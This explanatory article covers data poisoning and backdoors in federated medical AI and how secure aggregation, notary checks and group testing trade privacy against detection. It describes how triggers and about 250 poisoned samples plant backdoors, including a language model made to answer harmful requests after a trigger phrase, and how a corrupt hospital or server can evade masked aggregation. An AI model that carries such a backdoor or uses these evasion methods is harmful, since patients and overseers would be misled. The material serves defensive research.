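# Detecting data poisoning in medical AI without exposing patient records: secure aggregation, encrypted checks and differential privacy

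## Data poisoning in medical AI and why other hospitals' data cannot simply be inspected

Data poisoning means corrupting the records on which a machine-learning model trains, so that the finished model behaves as an attacker wants. Medical models train on records from many hospitals, clinics, imaging centres and laboratories, where people add data as part of their ordinary jobs. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, name radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators among those who could insert altered records without any special access. One such person could make a shared model misread the scans of chosen patients. Inspecting every hospital's records might expose the altered ones, but patient records have to stay where they are, and even the numbers that a hospital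 computes from them can reveal private information about patients. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check data, or to limit the damage that bad data can do, without anyone seeing it.

### Training, federated learning and the update

A classifier for chest radiographs is a function that takes in an image and returns a probability, such as the probability of pneumonia. It has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a program feeds the classifier labelled images and measures how far each prediction is from the label. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the error, and moves all the parameters a small step in that direction. The program repeats this many thousands of times. It never checks whether the labels are true, so a false label affects the parameters in the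 same way as a true one.

The simplest way to train on many hospitals' images is to copy them all to one place. Federated learning, which Google introduced, avoids the copying. A central server sends the current model to the hospitals. Each hospital trains it for a while on its own images, subtracts the parameters it received from the parameters it ended up with, and sends back only the difference. That difference is the hospital's update, and one such exchange is a round. The server then combines the updates, most often by the weighted average that Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, write in this form:

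new model = old model + w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w_KΔ_K

Here Δ₁ is the first hospital's update, w₁ is that hospital's share of all the training records in the round, and K is the number of hospitals taking part. The server then sends the new model to the hospitals, and the rounds continue until the model stops improving.

Suppose 20 hospitals each hold 5,000 chest radiographs and together train a pneumonia classifier with 10 million parameters. Each hospital's update is a list of 10 million numbers, about 40 megabytes at the usual four bytes per number. Because the hospitals hold equal shares of the data, each update has a weight of 1/20 in the average. If one hospital's set contains 250 poisoned images, they make up 5% of that hospital's data and 0.25% of all 100,000 images.

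### Poisoning, backdoors and honest mistakes

Someone can carry out data poisoning by altering the 250 images or their labels. The hospital's training software then runs as it should and sends out an update calculated correctly from corrupt data. In model poisoning, an attacker who controls the hospital's computer corrupts the update itself and can send any 10 million numbers, whatever the images look like. A check that the hospital calculated its update correctly can therefore catch model poisoning but not data poisoning.

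Attackers also differ in their goals. Some want the model to fail in general. Chen and colleagues call these Byzantine attacks, after the term in distributed computing for a participant who may send anything. Others plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when an input carries a particular mark or feature, called the trigger. In the running example, the 250 images share such a mark and are labelled "no pneumonia" whatever the lungs show. The finished model reads ordinary radiographs well but misses pneumonia when the mark is there. The trigger can also be a feature of the patient. Abtahi and colleagues worry especially about triggers that correlate with protected characteristics, since the failures would then affect one group of people.

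Radiologists at a careless hospital might well mislabel 250 of its 5,000 images by accident. Those errors fall on many kinds of images and push the model in different directions, so they largely cancel out and leave the model slightly worse everywhere. The poisoned images all push the model in the same direction, so their effects add up.

Bias in the data is much harder to tell from an attack. If a hospital has under-diagnosed pneumonia in some group of patients for years, its labels are wrong in a consistent direction, and the model will reproduce the pattern without anyone having planned it. An attack targeting the same group would produce the same kind of failure. Abtahi and colleagues point out that investigators would probably attribute it to a known health disparity and stop investigating. Investigators cannot tell from the model's errors alone whether somebody intended them. They also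 need to know where the records came from and who handled them.

### Why a good test score proves little

Developers normally test a classifier on images kept out of training. Suppose there are 2,000 of these and the model reads 90% of them correctly. That score would vary by about 0.7 percentage points from one test set to the next by chance alone. If two of the 2,000 images carry the trigger and the model gets both wrong, the score drops by a tenth of a point. More likely, no test image carries the trigger and the score does not change.

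Experiments show that a poisoned language model can appear normal in testing. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Without the phrase, the model still refused, even when the researchers supplied a similar-looking one, and it performed about as well as an unpoisoned model on standard language benchmarks. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that their corrupted models matched clean ones on the benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical language models.

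Test accuracy does catch clumsy attacks. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the dose of poison that made a backdoor highly effective also made ordinary accuracy collapse, so nobody would have deployed the model.

### How many poisoned records are enough

Adding more good images may not protect a model from 250 bad ones, judging by an experiment on language models. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They generally gave the larger models proportionally more text, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 created a backdoor in models of every size, even the largest, where they made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers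 measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 already meant visibly broken output, and the backdoored models ended above 200.

The pattern also held when the researchers fine-tuned finished models. As they raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still determined whether the attack worked. Recruiting more honest hospitals to a group would therefore lower the proportion of poisoned data without necessarily weakening the attack.

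It is unclear how far the number 250 applies to radiographs, because Souly and colleagues studied language models and scattered the poisoned documents at random through the training data. When they packed the poison densely into a few batches (the small groups of records that a model processes at each step), the attack needed more of it. They suspect that a model must take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. In the hospital example, all the poison is at one hospital and reaches the shared model only through an average with 19 clean updates, an arrangement the researchers did not test. They also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been introduced. So 250 is a plausible number for the example, but it is not a measured threshold for chest images.

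Abtahi and colleagues seem to come closer to the hospital setting. They reviewed 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough to compromise the main kinds of medical AI, usually with success rates of 60% or more. For the image-reading networks used in radiology and pathology, they put the success rate at 70% to 95% with the same number of samples, in datasets of 10,000 to a million images. They attribute this to repetition during training, because three to five passes through the data turn 250 poisoned images into 750 to 1,250 exposures to the false pattern.

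The imaging figures were measured in laboratory experiments, mostly on CIFAR and ImageNet, which are collections of everyday photographs, though some medical datasets were also used. The source cited for them is BadNets, a general 2019 study of backdoors in neural networks. The figure for federated training (at least 60% success with 250 samples from a single malicious participant) calls for even more caution because it concerns language models in a simulated federation. The source cited for it is a 2023 paper by Wan and colleagues, which Souly and colleagues describe as an attack on a single text model through its instruction data.

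The same article opens with an invented case in which an insider plants some 250 images in a training set of a million, causing a radiology system to miss early lung cancers in certain groups for years. The eight attack scenarios that follow, which range from a poisoned pneumonia detector to a rigged organ-allocation system, are also invented. Abtahi and colleagues call the scenarios threat models, "not documented incidents". Their estimates of how long an attack would go unnoticed, typically 6 to 12 months and sometimes years, are expert judgement, not measurements.

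They report no real case of a hospital model poisoned on purpose, and neither do Souly, Alber, Chen or their co-authors. That offers little reassurance, because a well-made backdoor is built to go unnoticed and few hospitals look for one. Without reported cases, no one can say whether such attacks happen or how often.

Alber and colleagues studied a different kind of harm. They planted medical misinformation in The Pile, a large public text collection that developers use to train language models, and found that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. According to the passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this was a million tokens out of 100 billion, spread over 2,000 articles, and it raised harmful content by 4.8%. Souly and colleagues got a much stronger effect with an eighth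 as many documents, but they were planting a backdoor, which ties one behaviour to one cue, whereas Alber and colleagues wanted false claims about vaccines to surface in ordinary answers. The number of records an attacker needs probably depends a good deal on what the model is supposed to learn from them, though Souly and colleagues leave this question open.

### Do the laboratory results hold up in practice?

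Chen and colleagues think that much of the research on federated learning exaggerates the danger. Many published attacks assume that the attacker takes part in every round, controls 20% to 50% of the participants, or can read the honest participants' updates. The researchers reran six known backdoor attacks under conditions they consider realistic. Only 1% to 10% of the 100 participants were malicious, the server picked 10 participants at random each round, and participants differed in data, computing power and network quality.

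Several attacks succeeded almost everywhere under the usual idealised conditions, but results were patchy under realistic ones. On Texas100, a tabular dataset, one attack kept working while three others stayed weak however much poison was used. Success often varied widely from round to round, and adding more poison did not reliably strengthen the backdoor. Several attacks still did very well on pictures and text, and Chen and colleagues conclude that backdoors "remain a real threat", though a less uniform one than the literature suggests.

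Hospitals should be careful about relying on these reassuring findings. Chen and colleagues had phones and other small devices in mind, and much of the protection they describe comes from random selection. If the server picks a tenth of the participants each round, the chance that a given attacker is picked five rounds in a row is 1 in 100,000. If 20 hospitals all take part in every round, an attacker among them is certain to be in all five. One corrupt hospital in 20 is also 5% of the participants, well within the range that Chen and colleagues call realistic. Hospitals do differ from one another in their patients and equipment, as the devices' users differ, and those differences may weaken some attacks. The experiments included no radiographs, so how much the differences would weaken this attack is unknown.

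Of the 14 ready-made federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues compared, 11 list no protection against poisoning. Most of them simply average the model updates they receive.

### Why the server cannot just open the updates

The server could check the 20 updates for an outlier before averaging them, but this could expose patient information. Each update is computed from patient records, and some of the information in those records can be recovered from it.

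The simplest possible classifier shows why. Give it one parameter per pixel and train it on a single image. The gradient is then

(prediction − label) × image

which is the patient's radiograph with every pixel multiplied by the same number. Anyone who holds the gradient holds the picture, give or take its brightness. Real networks have many layers and blend thousands of images into one update, so nothing comes out so easily. The principle survives, however. Someone who knows the old model and the update can search for images that would have produced such a change. This is gradient inversion, the reconstruction of training records from gradients or updates. Blending 5,000 images makes it far harder, but blending alone guarantees nothing about any particular patient.

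Membership inference is a more limited attack that tries to determine whether a given person's record was in the training data. It typically exploits models' tendency to fit the records they were trained on slightly better than new ones. If the training set came from a tuberculosis clinic, confirming that someone's record was in it amounts to revealing a diagnosis.

Research on federated learning is not always clear about whether model updates reveal private data. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, names gradient leakage and membership inference among the known threats in its introduction, but a few pages later repeats the familiar assurance that updates "do not reflect private or personal information about the users". The introduction is correct. Federated learning keeps the images at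 the hospital, which is a real gain, but it does not make the updates safe to publish. The survey adds that differences between participants' data make both poisoning and membership inference easier, and hospitals' data differ a great deal.

Opening the updates would not even guarantee a catch. In the example, 95% of the corrupt hospital's images are genuine, so most of its update points where an honest one would. An attacker who can edit the update directly can go further and keep it within the range of normal variation, as Abtahi and colleagues warn. Meanwhile a children's hospital among 19 general hospitals would stand out for perfectly good reasons. (Abtahi and colleagues also argue that privacy law itself gives attackers cover.)

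### Whom the records must stay hidden from

Privacy mechanisms protect against different opponents, and their guarantees make sense only when the opponent is stated. The mildest opponent is an honest but curious server, whose operator follows the agreed procedure exactly but studies everything that passes through. This could be a university computing centre that nobody suspects of sabotage but that should not see patients' scans.

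A malicious server breaks the procedure when doing so helps it. It may send one hospital a model altered so that the hospital's reply reveals more about its data, or it may lie about which hospitals took part in a round. A mechanism that protects against a curious operator who follows the procedure can fail completely against a malicious one.

The other hospitals can also study the shared model, since each of them receives it after every round. Hospitals that collude can pool what they know. If the server learns only the sum of the 20 updates, but 19 hospitals give it their own, it can subtract those from the sum to find the twentieth. No protocol that publishes an exact sum can prevent this, so designers state how many colluding members a system can tolerate.

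The poisoner, unlike a prying server, attacks the model and may have no interest in other people's records. Defending against one makes it harder to defend against the other, because whatever hides an honest hospital's update from the server hides a corrupt hospital's update just as well.

### Preventing, limiting, detecting, naming

Claims that a method "defends against poisoning" conflate four aims. Prevention means keeping the 250 images out of training. Limiting means letting them in but keeping them from changing the model much. Detection means finding out that something is wrong, and naming the source means identifying which hospital it came from.

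A method can achieve one of these without achieving the rest. If the server used the median of each parameter instead of the average, a single extreme update could do little harm, but nobody would learn that an attack had taken place. A radiologist who notices that the finished model keeps missing pneumonia on images with a certain mark has detected the backdoor, but she cannot tell which of the 20 participating hospitals it came from. Alber and colleagues check a language model's answers against a graph of established biomedical relationships. This check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but the model itself remains poisoned.

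Abtahi and colleagues arrange their own proposals in four layers, which cut across these aims:

- Detection and monitoring, through performance audits and through comparing the answers of several different models.
- Active defence, which includes adversarial training (practice on deliberately difficult inputs) and robust aggregation, meaning rules for combining updates that limit the effect of a few bad ones.
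- Policy and governance, with compulsory testing, staged deployment and plans for handling incidents.
- Architecture and design, which covers differential privacy (calibrated random noise that hides any one record's influence), models bound by explicit medical rules, and the vetting of suppliers.

For federated learning, they recommend robust aggregation as the main defence, although earlier in the same article they call it inadequate against sophisticated attackers. To find the source of an attack, they suggest that data stewards watch which hospitals' local models disagree most with the rest. They call this proposal theoretical and untested, but it also has a more basic problem. A hospital's local model is the old shared model plus the hospital's update, so the stewards would need to see the information that the hospitals are trying to hide.

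Naming the source is the most useful of the four aims, because the group must know the source before it can remove the bad records, warn the hospital and find out who did it. It is also the aim where a mistake does the most damage. While a false alarm about the model wastes some staff time, a false accusation may drive out an honest hospital whose patients differ from those elsewhere, which would make the model worse for patients like them.

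## Secure aggregation: what the server sees and what it can no longer check

Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the hospitals' updates but no single update. Averaging needs only the sum, so the shared model is almost exactly the same as it would be without the protocol. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), most of them at Google, designed a version for phones that many later ones build on. Their example is training a model to predict the next word of a text message without the company seeing what any one person typed. The same protocol works for hospitals, but it hides every hospital's update equally well, including a corrupt one's.

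### Masks that cancel

Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, called a mask, that nobody else knows. One hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. When the server adds up everything it receives, the masks cancel and only the sum of the updates is left.

In a simple example, three hospitals each have a single number as their update: 5 for A, 7 for B and 9 for C. A and B share the mask 30, A and C share 12, and B and C share 45. The arithmetic is modulo 100, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 99. For instance, −48 becomes 52 and 121 becomes 21.

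| Hospital | Update | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 + 30 + 12 | 47 |
| B | 7 | 7 − 30 + 45 | 22 |
| C | 9 | 9 − 12 − 45 | 52 |

The server adds 47, 22 and 52 and gets 121, which wraps to 21. That is also 5 + 7 + 9.

The wrapping is needed for secrecy, because in ordinary arithmetic a very large masked value would hint at a large update. On a circle of 100 numbers, if the mask is equally likely to be any of them, so is the masked value, and the 47 therefore contains no information about A's 5. Bonawitz and colleagues state the general result as a lemma that the masked values look uniformly random, except that they add up to the right sum.

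### Keys, dropouts and the second mask

An update with 10 million parameters needs masks with 10 million numbers, and sending a separate one to each of 19 partners would be slow. The hospitals exchange short keys instead. Each creates a private key, which it keeps, and a public key, which the server passes on to the others. A and B each combine their own private key with the other's public key, and both get the same secret number. This method is called Diffie-Hellman key agreement. The server sees only the public keys and cannot work out the secret number from them. A and B feed the number into a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short seed into a long list of random-looking numbers, and obtain identical masks.

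If a hospital drops out, some masks no longer cancel. Suppose C's connection fails after A and B have added their masks. The server has 47 + 22 = 69, which is the sum of A's and B's updates, 5 + 7, plus the leftover masks 12 and 45. Removing those masks requires either C's private key or its partners' secrets. So before sending any updates, each hospital splits its private key into pieces using Shamir's secret sharing and gives every other hospital a piece. Any group of a fixed size, called the threshold, can rebuild the key from its pieces, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. When C drops out, the remaining hospitals send the server their pieces of C's key. The server rebuilds the key, recomputes the masks 12 and 45, and subtracts them from 69 to get 12, the sum of A's and B's updates.

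But if C was only slow and its 52 arrives a minute later, the server already has the masks 12 and 45. It can add them back to get 109, which reduces to 9, C's unmasked update. A dishonest operator could cause this deliberately by claiming that C had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues prevent it with a self-mask, a further random number that each hospital adds on its own. If C's self-mask is 81, it sends 33 instead of 52. C also splits the seed of its self-mask into pieces and distributes them. At the end the server may ask for pieces of C's private key, if C dropped out, or pieces of its self-mask, if C's update arrived, and an honest hospital never hands over both. Should C's 33 arrive late, the server can remove the pairwise masks and get 90, but without the 81 it cannot go further. (A and B add self-masks too, and the server removes them before it reads the sum.)

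This only works if the server gives every hospital the same list of dropouts, an assumption that *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) states. A malicious server could tell half the group that C had dropped out and the other half that it had not, and so collect pieces of both secrets. In the version of the protocol for malicious servers, the hospitals sign the list of survivors and check each other's signatures before releasing anything.

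The threshold gives further protection. With 20 hospitals, it has to be at least 11 to stop the server from recovering both of a hospital's secrets. That would take 22 pieces, and 20 honest hospitals give out only one each. If the server might be colluding with up to six hospitals, Bonawitz and colleagues' rule raises the threshold to 14. The server then needs 28 pieces but can get only 26, two from each of the six colluders and one from each of the 14 honest hospitals. Any sum the server learns then includes contributions from at least eight honest hospitals.

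*Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) reduces the computation and communication that the protocol requires of each participant in a large group. Each participant shares masks with only a few neighbours, and the number of neighbours grows with the logarithm of the group's size. The network of neighbours must not split into separate clusters, because the masks would then cancel within each cluster and the server could compute each cluster's sum. If the server follows the protocol, each participant in a group of a billion needs the same amount of computation and communication as each participant in a group of a thousand did under the 2017 protocol. The reduction is much smaller for a group of twenty hospitals.

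### Why the sum cannot give a corrupt hospital away

The updates 1, 1 and 19 also add up to 21. If their pairwise masks happen to be 30, 16 and 51, the hospitals send 47, 22 and 52, the same numbers as before. The server's records are then identical in the two cases, and since all masks are equally likely, the records do not make one case more probable than the other. No test of the sum can tell the cases apart or identify C as the odd hospital. A median would separate them (it is 7 for the original updates and 1 for the new ones), but the server would have to see the individual updates to compute it.

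Equal sums lead to equal models, but the server can miss tampering if it can't tell the two cases apart. Suppose C would also have sent 1 if nobody had tampered with its data. The sum would then have been 3. The corrupt update moved it to 21, and the server can't tell that this is wrong, because a group with ordinary updates of 5, 7 and 9 would have the same total.

The general argument that hiding updates blocks detection has three premises:

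1. To find a corrupt hospital, someone has to find a difference between its update and the others'.
2. Secure aggregation hides those differences from the server, which learns only the sum.
3. The server cannot check what it cannot see.

The server therefore cannot identify the corrupt hospital, because that requires seeing how the hospitals' updates differ, and masking hides those differences. People may still notice an attack without seeing the updates, for example if a radiologist finds that the finished model misreads certain scans. Masking is mathematically proven to hide the differences as long as the keys are secure and not too many hospitals collude. A designer can choose to hide less, for example by letting the server see sums for smaller groups of hospitals.

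**Later cryptographic methods let the server check facts about updates it cannot see.** *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) lets the server check that hidden updates stay within size limits, and *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* describes how servers that do not collude can combine updates robustly while keeping each one private. The argument that the server cannot check what it cannot see therefore holds for plain masking, but it does not prove that privacy and detection are incompatible.

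Under plain masking, an attacker may not need to be subtle. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that secure aggregation lets an attacker submit any erroneous parameters, because nobody sees them. In the 20-hospital example, the corrupt hospital could multiply its update by 20 to cancel out the averaging, and the server would see only the sum.

Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that their protocol does not verify that an update is within any particular bounds. They expected to notice a grossly wrong sum and run the protocol again with different participants, but said that an attacker who only doubled its values would be hard to detect. Hospitals also could not safely repeat the run very often. If the server left out one hospital at a time until the sum looked normal, and the others sent the same updates as before, it could subtract each new sum from the original to recover the update of the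 hospital it had left out.

### Computation and rounding, but no noise

The masks cancel exactly, so secure aggregation adds no noise to the model. But it requires rounding, because modular arithmetic works on whole numbers and a neural network's parameters are fractions. Each hospital limits its values to an agreed range, divides the range into steps and sends the number of the nearest step. The modulus must be large enough that the true sum never wraps around.

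In the running example, secure aggregation increases traffic by about 31%, according to the formula from Bonawitz and colleagues. If each of the 10 million values takes 16 bits, a sum of 20 such values needs 21 bits, so a hospital sends about 26 megabytes instead of 20. The keys and their pieces add almost nothing. Most of the computing time goes into stretching seeds into masks, and dropouts increase it sharply. In a test with 500 participants and 100,000 values each, the server needed 2 seconds when everybody stayed and 62 seconds when 10% dropped out, because it had to regenerate the masks each missing participant shared with the remaining participants. Each participant needed less than a second.

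Researchers have kept trying to reduce this overhead. *DisAgg*, for example, reports that existing schemes often need many rounds of messages or cope badly with dropouts, so it has a small committee of participants do the adding.

### A trial on EEG recordings

Rajabi and Toorani (2026), in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, tried the method on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the electrical activity of the brain. They took 2,717 recordings from a public hospital collection, about half of them normal and half abnormal, and kept the first 10 seconds of each. They trained a small network of 60,034 parameters to tell the two kinds apart. They simulated the hospitals on a single computer, using 10 with 250 recordings each, 40 with 30 each, or 70 with 18 each. In each run, about four fifths of the simulated hospitals trained the model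 and the rest tested it.

The basic variant uses masks between neighbours, following Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, and assumes an honest but curious server. A stricter variant, meant for a malicious server, adds signatures and verifies that everyone has received consistent keys and participant lists. Rajabi and Toorani also ran each variant with a notary, a separate party that helps the hospitals check the server's addition. The table gives totals over 100 training rounds.

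| Participants | Whole run, unprotected → basic masking | Aggregation step, basic → strict with notary | Traffic, basic → basic with notary | Mean accuracy, four variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 → 2.7 hours | 9 → 50 seconds | 0.25 → 0.49 GB | 79.2–79.8% |
| 40 | 2.9 → 4.4 hours | 25 → 121 seconds | 1.0 → 2.0 GB | 67.4–77.7% |
| 70 | 5.0 → 7.8 hours | 49 → 202 seconds | 1.8 → 3.5 GB | 58.6–66.1% |

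The whole run took about 55% longer with basic masking in all three groups, but the cryptography can hardly explain this, because the logged aggregation step took less than a minute out of several hours. Even the participants' local training, which masking does not change, took at least a third longer than in the unprotected run. Something in the simulation software or the load on the computer probably explains much of the difference. The logs do clearly show that sparse neighbourhoods shorten aggregation, especially in the larger group. With 70 participants, aggregation took 814 seconds with the 2017 protocol and 49 seconds with the basic variant. With 10 participants, it took 11 seconds and 9 seconds, respectively.

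The accuracy figures are weak evidence of how masking affects accuracy, because Rajabi and Toorani did not keep the results of the unprotected runs for comparison. They also did not give every variant the same data split or random starting point. With 40 participants, basic masking reached 70.4% without the notary and 77.7% with it. The notary never changes an accepted update, so chance and the data split can evidently shift the result by several points. The lower scores in the larger groups may also come from the data, since the 10-participant runs trained on 2,000 recordings and the others on about 1,000. The trial does show that a model can learn from masked updates. It does not establish how much accuracy is lost to rounding, but with about 4 million steps per value the loss is probably very small.

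A classifier with 10 million parameters is about 167 times the size of this one. Each update would be 40 megabytes, so each of the 20 hospitals would upload 4 gigabytes over 100 rounds, which an ordinary hospital connection can handle.

### Checking the server is different from checking the hospitals

A hospital administrator can easily misread the words "malicious" and "verification" in the EEG study, because both concern the server. Suppose the notary in the three-hospital example announces the multiplier 3. Each hospital multiplies its unmasked update by 3 and sends the result, called its tag, to the notary. The notary receives 15, 21 and 27 and publishes their total, 63. When the server announces the sum 21, every hospital can confirm that 3 × 21 is 63. A false sum of 25 would give 75, and the hospitals would reject the round.

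With updates of 1, 1 and 19, the tags are 3, 3 and 57, which also total 63, so the check passes. The notary can use the check to confirm that the server correctly added the updates the hospitals submitted, but not to tell whether the hospitals should have submitted them.

In the real system the multiplier is a list of 60,034 random numbers, one for each parameter, and a tag is the sum of all the products. Each participant sends five tags per round. Because these five numbers summarise tens of thousands, the notary learns only a little about an update, though Rajabi and Toorani acknowledge that it learns something. Traffic roughly doubles, mainly because every participant must download the server's sum to check it.

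The method has gaps even as a check on the server. The server tells the notary who took part, so it can leave a hospital out of both the list and the sum without anyone noticing. The multipliers are also public before the server announces its result, so a dishonest server could look for a false sum that passes the check.

Rajabi and Toorani write that their framework "does not claim protection against all attacks on federated learning", and they list poisoning and backdoors among the exceptions. They did not simulate corrupt participants, deliberate dropouts or attacks by the server. Their experiment therefore measured the safeguards' effect on performance, and the argument that the safeguards are secure depends on the design.

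### Two defences that nobody switched on together

*Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) includes both a privacy attack and a poisoning attack. The model in the study turns a magnetic resonance (MRI) scan of the head into a synthetic computed tomography (CT) scan, which doctors can use to plan radiotherapy without giving the patient another dose of X-rays. The researchers had data on 102 patients from five centres. Four centres trained a network of about 27 million parameters for 20 rounds, and the fifth, with 23 patients, was used only for testing.

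The privacy attack was membership inference by somebody at the server who already had a patient's MRI and CT scans. The attacker computed the gradient those scans would produce and measured how closely its direction matched each centre's update. The researchers scored the attack by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a scan from the training set ranks above one from outside it. Without protection the attack scored between 0.92 and 0.99, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A separate attempt to reconstruct MRI scans from gradients produced only coarse outlines, even under conditions that favoured the attacker.

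With secure aggregation, the attack's AUC fell to 0.23, 0.46, 0.56 and 0.54 at the four centres. Raggio and colleagues call these values near-random, which is fair for the last three. An AUC of 0.23 means that the attack was wrong much more often than right, and an attacker who knew this could reverse every answer and reach 0.77. That centre had only 15 patients, so the figure may be due to chance, but it is poor evidence that nothing leaked. Image quality hardly changed. At the largest centre, the average error was 68.5 Hounsfield units (the CT density scale) without masking and 68.9 with it.

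For the poisoning attack, the researchers blended one centre's scans with random noise at a strength of 10%, 50% or 100%. They tested a different defence, a median taken separately for each parameter, against ordinary averaging. The table shows the average error in Hounsfield units when the largest centre, with 29 patients, trained on pure noise.

| Tested on | Averaging, no attack | Averaging, attack | Median, attack |
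|---|---|---|---|
| Centre with 15 patients | 87 | 765 | 85 |
| Centre with 14 patients | 119 | 790 | 123 |
| Centre with 21 patients | 95 | 740 | 127 |
| External centre | 107 | 787 | 131 |

The median rescued a model that averaging had made useless, though the remaining errors at two centres could still matter for a radiation dose. When the centre with 15 patients supplied scans with weak (10%) noise, averaging did slightly better than the median at two of the other centres. Raggio and colleagues suspect that noise this faint looks much like ordinary differences between scanners. The study tested no backdoor attacks, so the results do not show how a median would handle 250 radiographs with a trigger.

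The paper concludes that secure aggregation and the median are complementary defences. But the researchers never ran them together, and could not have done so with the standard protocols, because the server needs the individual values to find a median and secure aggregation gives it only their sum. They note that secure aggregation "offers no protection against poisoning" and that robust aggregation does not guarantee privacy. Hospitals that installed the tested tools as they stand would have to choose between the two defences, unless they computed the median under encryption.

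### What the sum still gives away

The sum of the updates is computed from patient records, and masking does not blur it. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that, with text messages, the server may still learn that someone in the group typed a certain word, but not who. In a group of 20 hospitals, the source may be easy to identify. If the sum suggests that the training data included a rare childhood disease, and only one of the hospitals treats children, the server's operator can guess where those patients were treated.

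Changes in membership can reveal more. If 20 hospitals take part in one round and 19 of them take part in the next, the difference between the two sums contains the missing hospital's update, partly obscured by changes in the other hospitals' updates. Late in training, when the model changes little from round to round, those changes may obscure it only slightly.

A malicious server can also get around secure aggregation by sending different participants different models, as Pasquini and colleagues showed in 2022 in work cited by Rajabi and Toorani. It can send 19 hospitals a model altered so that their gradients are zero for most parameters, and send the twentieth the genuine model. The masks still cancel, and for those parameters the sum is the twentieth hospital's update. Hospitals can guard against this by comparing short digital fingerprints of the models they received before they start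 training.

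## Testing group sums and the finished model instead of single updates

A server that learns only sums of the hospitals' updates can still test a sum by adding it to the old model and checking how well the result classifies radiographs with known labels. If the sum covers all 20 hospitals, a bad score shows that something is wrong but not which hospital caused it. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) gives up some privacy to identify the hospital. Its server collects sums over small, overlapping groups of hospitals and works out from the good and bad scores which hospital is responsible. The method comes from group testing, in which a laboratory mixes samples from many people and tests the mixtures for infection.

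### Twenty hospitals in a grid

Suppose the 20 hospitals form a grid of 4 rows and 5 columns. The hospitals in each row run secure aggregation among themselves, and so do the hospitals in each column. The server gets nine sums instead of 20 single updates, turns each into a model and tests all nine. If hospital 8 is corrupt and its data make the model worse on ordinary images, the results look like this:

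| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Row test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | pass |
| Row 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | fail |
| Row 3 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | pass |
| Row 4 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | pass |
| Column test | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | |

Only hospital 8 is in both failing groups. Each hospital sends its masked update twice, so a testing round needs about twice the usual traffic. Xhemrishi and colleagues tested only once, early in training, which adds little to the total traffic. An insider who starts altering records after that round would escape detection unless the server repeats the test.

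Testing group sums weakens privacy, because the server sees sums over only four or five hospitals and can add and subtract them to look for sums over fewer. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that the protection equals that of secure aggregation among r hospitals, where r is the smallest number of hospitals left in any such combination. For this grid r is 4, the size of one column, because no combination of rows and columns leaves fewer hospitals. Three colluding hospitals in a column can therefore work out the fourth one's update, whereas with a single sum over the whole group it would take 19 colluding hospitals to work out the remaining one's.

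The grid cannot always identify two corrupt hospitals. If they are 8 and 10, row 2 and columns 3 and 5 fail, which identifies both. If they are 8 and 20, rows 2 and 4 and columns 3 and 5 fail. The server cannot determine whether the corrupt pair is 8 and 20 or 10 and 18, because either would cause the same failures. Of the 190 possible pairs, 120 are ambiguous in this way.

A wrong test result causes similar trouble. Suppose each hospital has a 5% chance of being corrupt and each test a 5% chance of being wrong. Only hospital 8 is corrupt, but row 4 also fails by mistake, so the server suspects both 8 and 18. There are three simple explanations: 8 is corrupt and row 4 is a false alarm, 18 is corrupt and row 2 is a false alarm, or both are corrupt and every test is right. All three are equally likely, so the server has no reason to suspect 8 more than 18.

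Xhemrishi and colleagues do this kind of calculation for every hospital, using methods from error-correcting codes, and choose the groups so that the patterns are easier to tell apart. *SMTFL* (2025) instead scores participants in groups of three and splits each group in later rounds, so that an honest participant does not keep sharing the blame with a corrupt one. This takes longer and lets the server see sums over just three participants.

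### How well the group tests worked

Xhemrishi and colleagues simulated 15 participants in eight overlapping groups of four. One dataset, ISIC2019, consists of photographs of skin lesions, which they divided mainly by imaging equipment. The corrupt participants labelled melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, as harmless moles. The server tested each group's model on 100 images, then clustered the groups by their scores and the weights in their models' last layer. It treated the best-scoring cluster as clean and the rest as contaminated.

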